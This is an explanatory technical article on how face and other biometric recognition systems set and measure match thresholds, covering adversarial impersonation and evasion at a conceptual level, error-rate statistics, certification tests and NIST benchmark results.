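# Robustness of biometric recognition systems to small input perturbations

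## How a biometric system accepts or rejects a sample

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from physical or behavioural traits such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. It is used to unlock phones, approve bank payments and compare travellers with their passports. A sensor records a sample, and software compares it with one recorded earlier and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match; otherwise it rejects the sample. Whoever chooses the threshold has to allow for samples that differ a little from the expected ones because the light is poor, the person has aged, or somebody has altered the image to change the result. Robustness is the degree to which the decision stays the same despite such changes.

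### From photograph to template

At an automated border gate, a camera takes a picture of the traveller, which is the sample. A face detector, which is a neural network in most current systems, finds the face. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports that deployed systems then locate five landmarks on the face, rotate and scale the picture so that the landmarks fall on standard positions, and crop it. Most of the networks in the study take a crop of 112 by 112 pixels.

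These steps affect the decision as much as any later step does. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a case in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors. The choice of face detector also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that a network would no longer recognise the person. When they then changed only the face detector in front of that network, the success rate of the alterations fell by up to 78%.

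A second neural network, the extractor, turns the crop into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Its training has pushed pictures of the same person towards similar lists and pictures of different people towards dissimilar ones. The software scales the list to length one, and the result is the template. When the traveller enrolled, the system put a reference photograph through the same steps and stored the template that came out. (Strictly, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the field's standard glossary, reserves "template" for the stored list and calls the fresh one a probe. The computation is the same for both.)

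### The score and the threshold

Write x for the template of the fresh sample and y for the enrolled one. The rule is

accept if s(x, y) ≥ t,

where t is the decision threshold and s is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length one it is easy to compute: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

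This example uses templates of two numbers, and all values are illustrative. The extractor outputs (4, 3) for the traveller. The length of that vector is √(16 + 9) = 5, so scaling it to unit length gives x = (0.8, 0.6). If the enrolled template is y = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The score is above the threshold t = 0.4, so the gate opens. If a stranger with the template (0.96, −0.28) tries the same passport, the score is 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352, an angle of about 69 degrees, and the gate stays shut. Both decisions are correct, so an error count does not distinguish between them, but the margin, the distance between score and threshold, is 0.56 for the traveller and only 0.048 for the stranger.

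A threshold t is meaningful only for a particular network and preprocessing method. Parlayıcı and colleagues set thresholds for four face networks so that each accepted 1% of pairs of different people. On aligned crops, the threshold was 0.179 for IR152 and 0.467 for FaceNet, so IR152 would accept a pair scoring 0.3 and FaceNet would reject it. Preprocessing also changes the threshold. For a third network, MobileFace, it was 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole photographs shrunk to size, because shared background and framing make pictures of different people more alike. A threshold copied from another installation or a publication is therefore unreliable until it has been checked on the system that will use it.

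### The accepted region

All vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. Those within a given angle of y form a cap around it, like the polar cap on a globe, and the rule accepts exactly the templates in this cap. The cap's angular radius is arccos(t), which shrinks as t rises, from 66 degrees at t = 0.4 to 53 degrees at t = 0.6 and 37 degrees at t = 0.8.

In many dimensions, the cap shrinks very fast as the threshold t rises. For 512-number templates, a cap with t = 0.2 covers between two and three millionths of the sphere's surface, and raising t to 0.3 makes it about a million times smaller. Error rates have to be measured rather than calculated from this geometry, because faces are not spread evenly over the sphere. If they were, strangers would almost never match at such thresholds, but IR152 accepts 1% of strangers at 0.179.

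One person produces many different templates, because pose, light and expression vary from picture to picture. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) models each person as a small cap of angular radius ρ. Two pictures of the same person are then certain to match if the cap's full width, 2ρ, is less than the permitted angle, arccos(t). Two people are certain not to match if the centres of their caps are more than arccos(t) + 2ρ apart. With t = 0.4 and an illustrative ρ of 10 degrees, pictures of one person differ by at most 20 degrees, well within the permitted 66, but the centres for any two people must be more than 86 degrees apart. Identical twins are unlikely to meet that condition. Real photographs, some of them blurred or half in profile, do not stay within 10 degrees of a centre, so some false matches and false non-matches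 are to be expected.

An attacker changes an image's pixels rather than its template directly, so the relevant set is all images whose templates fall in the cap, called the pre-image of the cap. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and the network maps these values onto the sphere in a complicated way. As a result, the smooth circular edge of the cap corresponds to a very irregular boundary among images. Even when a photograph's template lies deep inside the cap, a small change to the pixels in the right direction can move the template outside it.

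An experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues suggests how irregular the boundary between accepted and rejected images is. They took photographs with small computed changes that stopped face networks from recognising the person. They then shifted the points at which the software samples the picture by half a pixel of the shrunken image, a change no human viewer would notice. The shift lowered one standard attack method's success rate against the IR152 network by 55.5 percentage points. It lowered the success rate of another method, which uses coarser patterns concentrated on the face, by at most 3.5 points on any network. Evidently, some pockets of rejected images around a genuine photograph are so thin that a half-pixel shift moves an image out of them, while others are broad.

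The accepted region also contains artificially generated images. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) describes generating face images from FaceNet templates and testing whether the system matched them to the original person. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which addresses the same problem, counts a reconstruction as successful only if a network other than the one that produced the template accepts it. This test is more informative because an image that merely exploits the quirks of one network's boundary will tend to fail it.

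### Two errors and two attacks

In verification (1:1), a person claims an identity and the system compares the sample with the template enrolled for that identity. In identification (1:N), the person claims no identity and the system searches the templates of N enrolled people. Verification therefore involves one cap and identification involves N, and a stranger whose template falls in any of the N caps causes a false alarm.

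A comparison of two samples is mated if they come from the same person and non-mated if they come from different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that it rejects. Raising the threshold t never increases the FMR or decreases the FNMR. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives results from the continuing test of face algorithms at NIST, the US standards institute. An algorithm from the company Iris ID, which ranked somewhat above the middle of a field of more than 350, rejected about one in 93 mated comparisons (an FNMR of 0.0108) at a threshold that accepted one in a million non-mated comparisons (an FMR of 0.000001).

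Many suppliers say "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of "false match" and "false non-match". Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* explains why this can mislead. Someone who applies for a first identity card claims not to be in the database. If the system wrongly matches the applicant to another person, the false match leads to a rejection.

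As ISO/IEC define them, the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) cover only completed comparisons, so a picture in which the detector finds no face counts towards neither. Someone who defeats the detector therefore escapes recognition without adding to the FNMR. Standard tests also measure the FMR with zero-effort impostors, people whose own unaltered samples the tester compares with somebody else's template. ISO/IEC warn that such comparisons do not accurately model a system facing real impostors. An FMR of one in a million describes how often these samples match by chance and puts no bound on how often the system accepts a crafted image.

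An attacker crafts an image for either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, the attacker wants to be accepted as someone else, which requires s(x, y) ≥ t for the victim's template y. In evasion, also called dodging or obfuscation, the attacker wants to go unrecognised, which requires s(x, y) < t for the attacker's own enrolled template. Evasion should be easier because the attacker can leave the cap around their own template in any direction, whereas impersonation requires reaching a particular cap elsewhere on the sphere. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports results that suggest this. Printed-style patches optimised for evasion reduced mean average precision, a retrieval score, from 90% to 0.4% when the attacker knew the model, while targeted impersonation succeeded in 27% of cases on a set of celebrity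 faces. Because the two figures measure different things, they do not show how much harder impersonation is.

An image altered to match another person can still match the original person. With t = 0.4, two enrolled templates at right angles have caps that overlap widely, and a template halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both. Morphing attacks exploit this overlap by blending two people's photographs into one image that can match both.

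Raising the threshold t makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, because it brings the edge of the cap closer to the rightful person's samples and so shortens the distance an evader has to cover. A high threshold is therefore cautious for unlocking a phone but may be lax for a camera that looks for wanted persons, since they benefit from not being matched.

### Three kinds of change to the input

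Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, define robustness as the probability, over pairs of pictures, that no permitted change to the input produces a wrong decision. This probability depends on which changes are permitted. In their example, a tester allows glasses that cover up to 5% or 10% of the image and lens distortion of up to 10 or 15 degrees, and reports four separate numbers because weakness against one type of change does not imply weakness against another. Three broad kinds of change need separate treatment because they enter the pipeline at different places and require different things of an attacker.

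Samples vary naturally, without any attacker. Pose, light, expression, age and anything that covers part of the face change the image the camera captures, and compression and resizing change the file afterwards. A mismatch can also arise because the enrolled photograph stays the same for years while the person changes. ISO/IEC call this effect reference ageing and note that error rates generally rise with the age of the reference. Because nobody selects these changes for their effect on the score, averages over a representative set of samples describe them reasonably well.

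Computed perturbations are found by an algorithm that searches among all the small changes to an image for one that pushes the score across the threshold. The system's average performance reveals little about the worst case that such a search finds. The attacker usually alters the image file before face detection, and so must control the file. This is realistic wherever pictures come from devices outside the operator's control. *StyleAT* (2026), a work on defending face recognition, names social media uploads and remote customer checks as examples. A border gate with its own camera gives no such access, but some perturbations still work when worn, so they can reach the system through the camera. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists stickers, glasses, printed 3D masks and projected light, and adds that these often need equipment or have to be made for one particular person.

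Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the system. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which pixel changes move the score most. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the outputs, and commonly computes the perturbation on a substitute network in the hope that it will transfer to the real one. *StyleAT* adds a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the recognition network but not the defence around it. The detector experiment by Croft and colleagues suggests that these categories are incomplete, because the attacker knew the recognition network completely but the attack still lost much of its effect because the attacker did not know the preprocessing. To impersonate someone, an attacker also needs a picture or template of the victim, whereas an evader can work from pictures of themselves.

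An attacker can use a physical or injected fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a synthetic video of the victim, without relying on a small perturbation. The recognition network may be working correctly when it accepts the fake. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, but must control how the fake enters the system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of a standard, refers to nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system and distinguishes two that concern the sample itself. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts the fake in front of the sensor, where presentation attack detection (PAD), an automatic check for a live person, may catch it. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the captured sample with the fake in the data stream before template extraction,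 for instance through software that imitates a webcam. This requires control of the device or the connection, but the attacker never has to show the camera anything.

An attack can combine a computed perturbation with an injection, as when someone feeds a perturbed photograph into a remote identity check through a false webcam. Submitting the same file through the ordinary upload form tests only the recognition network, while injecting an unaltered portrait of the victim tests only the protection of the data stream.

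## Measuring false matches and false non-matches

A tester measures the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) by running the system on pairs of samples already known to come from the same person (mated) or from different people (non-mated). NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the procedure for faces, in which the tester collects both kinds of pairs and computes a score for each. The FMR is the fraction of non-mated pairs that the system wrongly matches, and the FNMR is the fraction of mated pairs that it fails to match.

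The FMR depends heavily on which non-mated pairs are compared. NIST says to pair people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports results for men aged 20 to 35, using one commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold. Pairs of men born in Poland falsely matched in about one in 24,000 comparisons, pairs born in Ghana in about one in 1,550, and pairs with one man from each country in at most about one in a million. Pairing people at random therefore gives a misleadingly low FMR, because an impostor who can choose whose passport to borrow will choose somebody similar.

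In NIST's searches of 12 million police photographs, Grother traces unusually high non-mated scores to twins, siblings, and people whom the database lists under two identities. Pairs from the last group are mislabelled, because both photographs show the same person. At a target FMR of one in a million, a handful of these pairs can determine the threshold, so the highest-scoring non-mated pairs are worth checking by eye.

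### The error trade-off curve

The tester plots histograms of the mated and non-mated scores on one axis. Mated scores cluster at the high end and non-mated scores at the low end, and no threshold can separate them where the tails overlap. The tester then sweeps the threshold t from the lowest score to the highest and records both error rates at each value. Plotting FNMR against FMR gives the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, with one point per threshold. The axes are usually logarithmic, or stretched in a similar way, because the useful FMRs run from about one in 100 down to one in a million, and a linear axis would crowd nearly all of them together at its edge.

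In two illustrative systems, A and B, mated scores average 0.5, non-mated scores average 0, and both kinds of score follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In system A, both kinds have a standard deviation of 0.10. In system B, the standard deviation is 0.06 for non-mated scores and 0.16 for mated scores.

| FMR | Threshold, A | FNMR, A | Threshold, B | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.233 | 0.4% | 0.140 | 1.2% |
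| 1 in 1,000 | 0.309 | 2.8% | 0.185 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.372 | 10% | 0.223 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.475 | 40% | 0.285 | 9.0% |

The curves cross near an FMR of one in 1,000. Suppliers and researchers often reduce such a curve to its equal error rate, the value at the threshold where FMR equals FNMR. This rate is 0.6% for A and 1.2% for B, so A is twice as good by this measure. At an FMR of one in a million, however, A rejects more than four times as many rightful users as B.

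The equal error rate misleads here because it describes a threshold at which A accepts about one stranger in 160, too many for a system guarding anything valuable. The result at that threshold depends on the bulk of the two distributions, whereas the result at a very low FMR depends on the extreme upper tail of the non-mated scores. A tester can't safely extrapolate from the bulk to the tail, because the normal distribution in the example is an assumption and real tails contain twins and bad photographs. An accuracy figure given alone is misleading in the same way. Grother, Ngan and Watson suggest in *NIST Symposium* that a buyer who hears "99.5% accurate" should ask at what false accept rate.

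### How many comparisons a claim needs

Suppose the true FMR is p and a tester makes n independent non-mated comparisons. The probability of seeing no false match at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester does see none, any p that would make this outcome less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n independent comparisons produce no false matches, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the false match rate (FMR) satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of 3. Showing that the FMR is at most one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million. At 80% confidence, the constant falls from 3 to 1.61 (−ln 0.2). A single false match raises the 95% bound to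 about 4.7/n.

The rule holds only if the tester fixed the threshold before the test. A tester who sets t just above the highest non-mated score in the data will always count zero false matches, so that count is not evidence of a low false match rate.

An upper bound may be enough for a pass or fail decision, but comparing two systems requires an estimate of the error rate itself. Under the usual guide, the rule of 30, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. When errors are rare and independent, their count varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about its square root. For 30 errors, the standard deviation is about 5.5, or 18% of the count, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or about 30%. Measuring an FMR of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 300,000 comparisons, and measuring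 one in a million takes about 30 million. An FNMR of 1% takes only about 3,000, but these are harder to collect because each mated comparison requires a person to present themselves again.

### When the same people appear in many pairs

Non-mated comparisons are easy to collect in large numbers because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about 2,450 people are enough for 3 million pairs. But both rules assume independent comparisons, and pairs that share a person are not independent. Someone whose face, or one blurred photograph of it, resembles many others produces a cluster of false matches, and a test that happens not to include that person misses the whole cluster.

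A hypothetical population shows how much dependence between pairs can matter. Suppose one person in 500 matches 5% of strangers, and nobody else ever causes a false match. About one pair in 250 includes such a person, so the true FMR is one in 5,000. A test crew of 245 people forms 29,890 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the chance of seeing no false match would be about 0.25%. The actual chance is about 61%, because 61% of crews that size would include nobody who causes false matches. Most such tests would therefore find no false matches and, by the rule of 3, report an FMR below about one in 10,000, half the true value.

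The most cautious approach uses each person only once, which leaves 122 pairs from 245 people and a loose 95% bound of 2.5%. The bound this group can support is between 0.01% and 2.5%, depending on how unevenly false matches are distributed among people.

### A certification test in practice

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login devices, bases its test on these numbers. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) prescribes crews of 25 people for the less demanding levels, 245 for the stricter ones, and 100 at the higher level for remote identity checks. The arithmetic for a test with no false accepts is as follows.

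| People | Pairs | 95% bound (3/n) | 80% bound (1.61/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1.0% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.061% | 0.033% |
| 245 | 29,890 | 0.010% | 0.0054% |

The alliance's table labels the whole row "3/C", where C is the number of pairs, but the entries for 25 and 100 people use 1.61 instead of 3. The entry for 100 people also has a misplaced decimal point (0.325% instead of 0.0325%). The difference in numerator matters most for the crew of 100, where a test with no false matches supports the required rate of one in 3,000 at 80% confidence but only one in 1,650 at 95%.

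For fingerprints, the rules let up to four fingers of one person count as different subjects. Two fingers each from 123 people give 30,012 pairs of fingers from different people, which meets the required number with half as many people as using one finger each. If some people's fingers are harder to tell apart than others', using fewer people weakens the test.

When a test produces false accepts, the laboratory estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, a method called a bootstrap. In each round, it draws 245 subjects at random from the test crew, allowing repeats. For each subject, it draws 244 enrolled templates of other people and a set of the subject's recorded transactions, again allowing repeats. It then calculates the false accept rate for the round. After at least 1,000 rounds, the rate must be below the limit in at least 80% of them. The FIDO Alliance's simulation with five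 transactions per person made 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons. A limit of one in 10,000 then allowed 23 false accepts, a measured rate of one in 13,000. At 95% confidence instead of 80%, it would have allowed 17.

Resampling whole people is the right way to account for comparisons that share a person. Someone who causes many false matches will appear twice in some rounds and not at all in others, which widens the spread of results. The simulation scattered its errors at random, so a real system whose errors cluster would have to make fewer than 23 errors to pass. If there are no errors to resample, however, every round gives zero, and the laboratory falls back on the rule of 3 with all 29,890 pairs counted as independent. The illustrative population above would usually pass.

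At the levels with 25 people, the supplier must also document a false accept rate of one in 10,000 from its own data, and the laboratory checks that its own result is consistent with that rate. Ten transactions per person give 25 × 10 × 24 = 6,000 comparisons, so a single false accept puts the measured rate above one in 10,000. The check therefore amounts to confirming that there are no false accepts among 25 people, which can expose a badly wrong claim but is only weak evidence that the claimed rate is correct.

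### Attempts, transactions and failures to acquire

The FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons, but a user experiences a transaction, which may include several attempts before the system finally accepts or rejects the user. The ISO/IEC testing standard uses the terms false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) only for transactions, and the FIDO test measures these rates. The supplier fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance.

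For example, if a system with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of 3% allows three attempts, a stranger's chance of acceptance rises to nearly 3 in 10,000. A rightful user's chance of rejection falls to 0.03³, or about 3 in 100,000, if the attempts are independent. They seldom are, because bad light or an old enrolled photograph that made the first attempt fail will probably make the second fail too. A supplier that quotes false matches per attempt and false rejections per transaction is reporting the lower figure for each error, and counting both the same way would raise one of them.

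Sometimes the system gets no usable sample at all, which is a failure to acquire. For a single attempt,

FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR,

where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate. With an illustrative FTA of 2% and FNMR of 1%, the system turns away almost 3% of rightful users. The FIDO Alliance counts a mated transaction as a false rejection if every attempt ends in a failure to acquire. It leaves such failures out of the FAR, which the laboratory computes afterwards from stored transactions. A person who cannot enrol after three tries does not count as a false rejection either, and the laboratory recruits somebody else. Anyone buying a system for the general public should therefore ask for the failure-to-enrol rate as well.

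A supplier can lower the FNMR by refusing poor images. Grother and colleagues contrast airport cameras that check for a face and its quality before accepting a picture with cameras that accept whatever they take. The second kind never fails to capture but has a higher FNMR. Comparing the two on FNMR alone would reward the first kind for recording errors as failures to capture instead of false non-matches.

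### Current results for faces

NIST runs what Grother and colleagues call a technology test, in which algorithms compare stored images. It scales to millions of people and is exactly repeatable, but it doesn't measure how often the camera rejects an image or how people interact with the camera. The FIDO design is a scenario test, in which volunteers use the device in a laboratory, and cost limits it to hundreds of people. In an operational test, the tester observes the installed system in real use and generally doesn't know who is an impostor.

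The figures below are NIST's, as transcribed on 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing suppliers. At that time, NIST listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The two people in each non-mated pair are of the same sex.

| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
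| Police photographs 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam images | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best results have barely changed since March 2023, when they were 0.21% for police photographs and 0.16% for visa against border images. The large gains came earlier. The developer Rank One Computing, for example, reduced its FNMR at an FMR of one in a million from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. The company, now called ROC (2024), has argued that some of NIST's benchmarks are saturated and that testers need to measure FNMR at lower FMRs.

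Current rankings of algorithms are no evidence about a system bought ten years ago, which may still be running an algorithm from before those gains. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 give the pair a score that fewer than one in 2 million non-mated pairs would reach. With an algorithm from 2014, 48% of non-mated pairs would score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

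### What poor images do to the error rates

The algorithms differ far more on poor images than on good photographs. Turning the head by 45 degrees or more raises the median FNMR about fivefold, from 0.78% to 3.85%, but raises the lowest only from 0.14% to 0.24%. Replacing the visa photograph with a second webcam image raises the median sixfold and doubles the lowest. Kiosk images are hard for every algorithm because nobody supervises the capture, many faces tilt downwards, and some are partly out of the frame. On these images, the best algorithm rejects one rightful person in 30, even at an FMR ten times higher than in the border tests.

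Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, light, blur, resolution, expression and covering of the face. Most errors that good algorithms still make involve very poor images, long-term ageing, children or injury. Twelve years of ageing hardly affects the best algorithm's accuracy on adults, as the table shows. The interval between photos matters much more for children. According to Grother and colleagues, recognition often fails when a photo taken at age 12 is compared with one taken at 22, but rarely when the photos are taken at 22 and 32.

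Some image faults affect some people more than others. Many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, which can leave dark skin underexposed and remove detail that the algorithm needs. For one American algorithm, Grother and colleagues report false non-match rates between 0.16% and 0.54%, depending on country of birth. They attribute part of such differences to photography rather than to the algorithm. If so, better lighting would help more than a new threshold.

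A certificate may provide little information about such conditions. The FIDO Alliance asks for test subjects who know the device and want to succeed, and its laboratories do not have to test in surroundings that would only increase false rejections. For remote identity checks, it requires at least 90 pixels between the eyes in the document photograph, whereas the average in NIST's border images is 38.

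Many systems screen images with a quality score, which predicts from a single image whether it will match later. NIST has tested such scores by starting from an FNMR of 1%, discarding the images with the worst scores and measuring the FNMR again. In a round described in Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*, discarding the worst 1% reduced the FNMR to 0.59% with one of the best scoring methods, so more than half of the failures involved images that had passed the quality check. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which poor scores did not always predict matching failures. A quality limit that suited an older algorithm may now exclude images that a newer one would match, adding failures to acquire and preventing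 few errors. After changing the algorithm, an operator should set the quality limit again using fresh mated comparisons.

A poor image can cause a false match as well as a false non-match. Grother shows that the FMR rises along with the FNMR as the head turns away from the camera, and gives an example of a 32-by-24-pixel face image that scores highly against a stranger. NIST's league table cannot show this effect because it reports each FNMR at a stated FMR, whereas an installed system normally uses one threshold for all images. The tester therefore has to measure both rates at the installed threshold, separately for each kind of poor image the site will produce. If the FMR rises at low resolution, a minimum image size protects against impostors and also reduces false rejections of rightful users.

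## Choosing the decision threshold

An operator can choose any threshold on the error trade-off curve. One way is to fix the false match rate (FMR) and accept whatever false non-match rate (FNMR) results. Another is to weigh the two errors by what they cost. Where people check the results, a third is to set the threshold so that the reviewers can keep up. An illustrative system makes the three easier to compare. Its non-mated scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its mated scores follow one with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. (These are not cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1. The scale of a score is arbitrary.)

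| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 3.719 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 4.753 | 1 in a million | 10.6% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second, or from the second to the third, makes false matches a hundred times rarer. After the first move, the system rejects about one more rightful user in 100, but after the second it rejects more than nine additional users in 100.

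### Fixing the false match rate

The first method is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They capped one kind of error at a chosen rate α and looked for the test that minimized the other. For a system that outputs a single score, the FNMR never falls as the threshold t rises, so the best choice is the lowest t at which the FMR does not exceed α. With 300,000 non-mated scores and α at one in 10,000, the tester can allow 30 false matches and sets t at the 30th-highest score. The tester then needs scores from people who were not used to set t to confirm the FMR.

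Official requirements mostly take this form. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-63B-4, covers people who log in to US government systems over a network. It requires an FMR of one in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors. This limit applies to every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. The guidelines also require one fixed threshold for everybody. They recommend an FNMR below 5% but do not require it. In the example, a threshold of 3.719 satisfies both figures, while 4.753 is far stricter than the FMR requirement and misses the FNMR recommendation.

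Temoshok and colleagues treat false matches and false non-matches differently because a rejected rightful user can usually try again or log in another way. Their rules require the operator to offer a non-biometric alternative. This reasoning does not apply to a police search, where a missed match goes unnoticed, so nobody repeats the search.

The FIDO Alliance limits the false accept rate to one in 10,000 for login devices and one in 3,000 for the higher level of remote identity checks. These limits apply to whole transactions, so a login device that allows five attempts needs an FMR of about one in 50,000 per comparison. The FIDO Alliance set the false reject limit at 3% in a 2017 draft and raised it to 5% in 2020. In 2024 it added an optional evaluation of differences between demographic groups.

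Verifying NIST's requirement that every group meet the limit takes many test subjects, because under the rule of 3 each group needs at least 245 of its own. Two sexes and, for illustration, three bands of skin tone make six groups, which together need at least 1,470 people. A test of 245 people drawn from the whole population would provide little information about any one group.

### Minimising expected cost

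Fixing the FMR takes no account of how much harm each error does. The alternative is to estimate that harm and choose the threshold with the lowest average cost per attempt:

expected cost(t) = π × C_FM × FMR(t) + (1 − π) × C_FNM × FNMR(t).

Here π is the share of attempts that come from impostors (the prior), C_FM is the cost of a false match and C_FNM is the cost of a false non-match. Raising t slightly saves some false matches and adds some false non-matches. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance, which happens when

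f_M(t) / f_N(t) = π × C_FM / ((1 − π) × C_FNM),

where f_M and f_N are the heights of the mated and non-mated score distributions at t. For the two normal distributions, the left side equals exp(6t − 18), so the best threshold is

t = 3 + (1/6) × ln[π × C_FM / ((1 − π) × C_FNM)].

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, a false match costs £10,000, and a false non-match costs £1 in staff time. The ratio in square brackets is then about 10, and the best threshold is 3.38.

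| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Cost per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | £100 |
| 3.384 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.44% | £8 |
| 3.719 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | £12 |
| 4.753 | 1 in a million | 10.6% | £106 |

The strictest threshold costs slightly more than the loosest, because nearly all the people it turns away are rightful users.

Nobody knows π or C_FM precisely, but the formula takes their logarithm, so even large errors in them have a limited effect on the best threshold. If the true C_FM is a hundred times the operator's estimate, the best threshold moves from 3.38 to 4.15, where the FMR is about one in 60,000 and the FNMR is 3.2%. A rough estimate is therefore enough to rule out extreme thresholds, but not to choose between 3.4 and 3.7.

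A more serious weakness is that the FMR in the formula covers only zero-effort impostors, which is one reason Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only together with a physical device. Suppose that impostors craft samples whose scores are normally distributed around 5 instead of 0 (again illustrative). A threshold of 3.719 accepts 90% of them, and 4.753 still accepts 60%. The higher threshold makes chance matches a hundred times rarer but reduces the success rate of crafted samples by only a third, and it rejects nearly ten times as many rightful users. An operator who expects such attacks should add a term for them to the formula, with its own prior and measured acceptance rate at each threshold. If that term dominates, spending money on detecting crafted samples will probably help more than raising the threshold.

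### Searching a list of N people

In identification, each of the N comparisons is a chance of a false match. If the person is not enrolled, a single comparison correctly fails to match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N fail to match with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The probability of at least one false match, called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is therefore

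FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When N × FMR is small, the FPIR is roughly equal to it. With an FMR of one in a million:

| People enrolled | FPIR | False candidates per search, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 19,000,000 | almost 100% | 19 |

A threshold that would be very strict for unlocking a phone thus returns a stranger in nearly two thirds of searches against a million people. To lower the FPIR to 1% with that many people, the FMR must be about one in 100 million. In the two-normal example, this requires a threshold of 5.61, at which the system misses 35% of the enrolled people it searches for.

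The N comparisons in a real search are not independent, because they all share one sample. Suppose that a tenth of samples, perhaps the blurred ones, match strangers at a rate of one in 100,000 and the rest never do. The average FMR is still one in a million, and a search of a million people returns one false candidate on average. But these false candidates all come from a tenth of the searches, so the FPIR is about 10% instead of 63%. The formula gives a sensible first estimate for planning, but a reliable figure requires a test on a list of realistic size.

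### Fixing the reviewers' workload

When people check each candidate, their time limits how many the system can usefully return. If reviewers can examine W false candidates a day and the system runs S searches a day, the threshold must satisfy

S × N × FMR(t) ≤ W.

As an illustration, a system that searches a million people 100 times a day and has capacity for 50 candidates a day needs an FMR of one in 2 million. In the example, this FMR requires a threshold of 4.89, which gives an FNMR of 13.4%. Average workload depends only on the average FMR, so clustering does not invalidate this calculation as it does the FPIR formula.

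The drawback is that staffing and list size now determine the error rates. If the list doubles to 2 million people and the number of reviewers doesn't change, the threshold has to rise to 5.03, which raises the FNMR to 16.5%, even though nobody has decided that more misses are acceptable. An operator who works this way also needs to set a maximum FNMR, and to hire reviewers or shorten the list when the system reaches it.

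Some operators use no threshold and always return a set number of top-scoring candidates, such as 20, which keeps the reviewers' workload per search constant. But a search for someone who is not enrolled also returns 20 candidates, with no indication that all of them are wrong, and avoiding a false match then depends on the reviewers rejecting every one.

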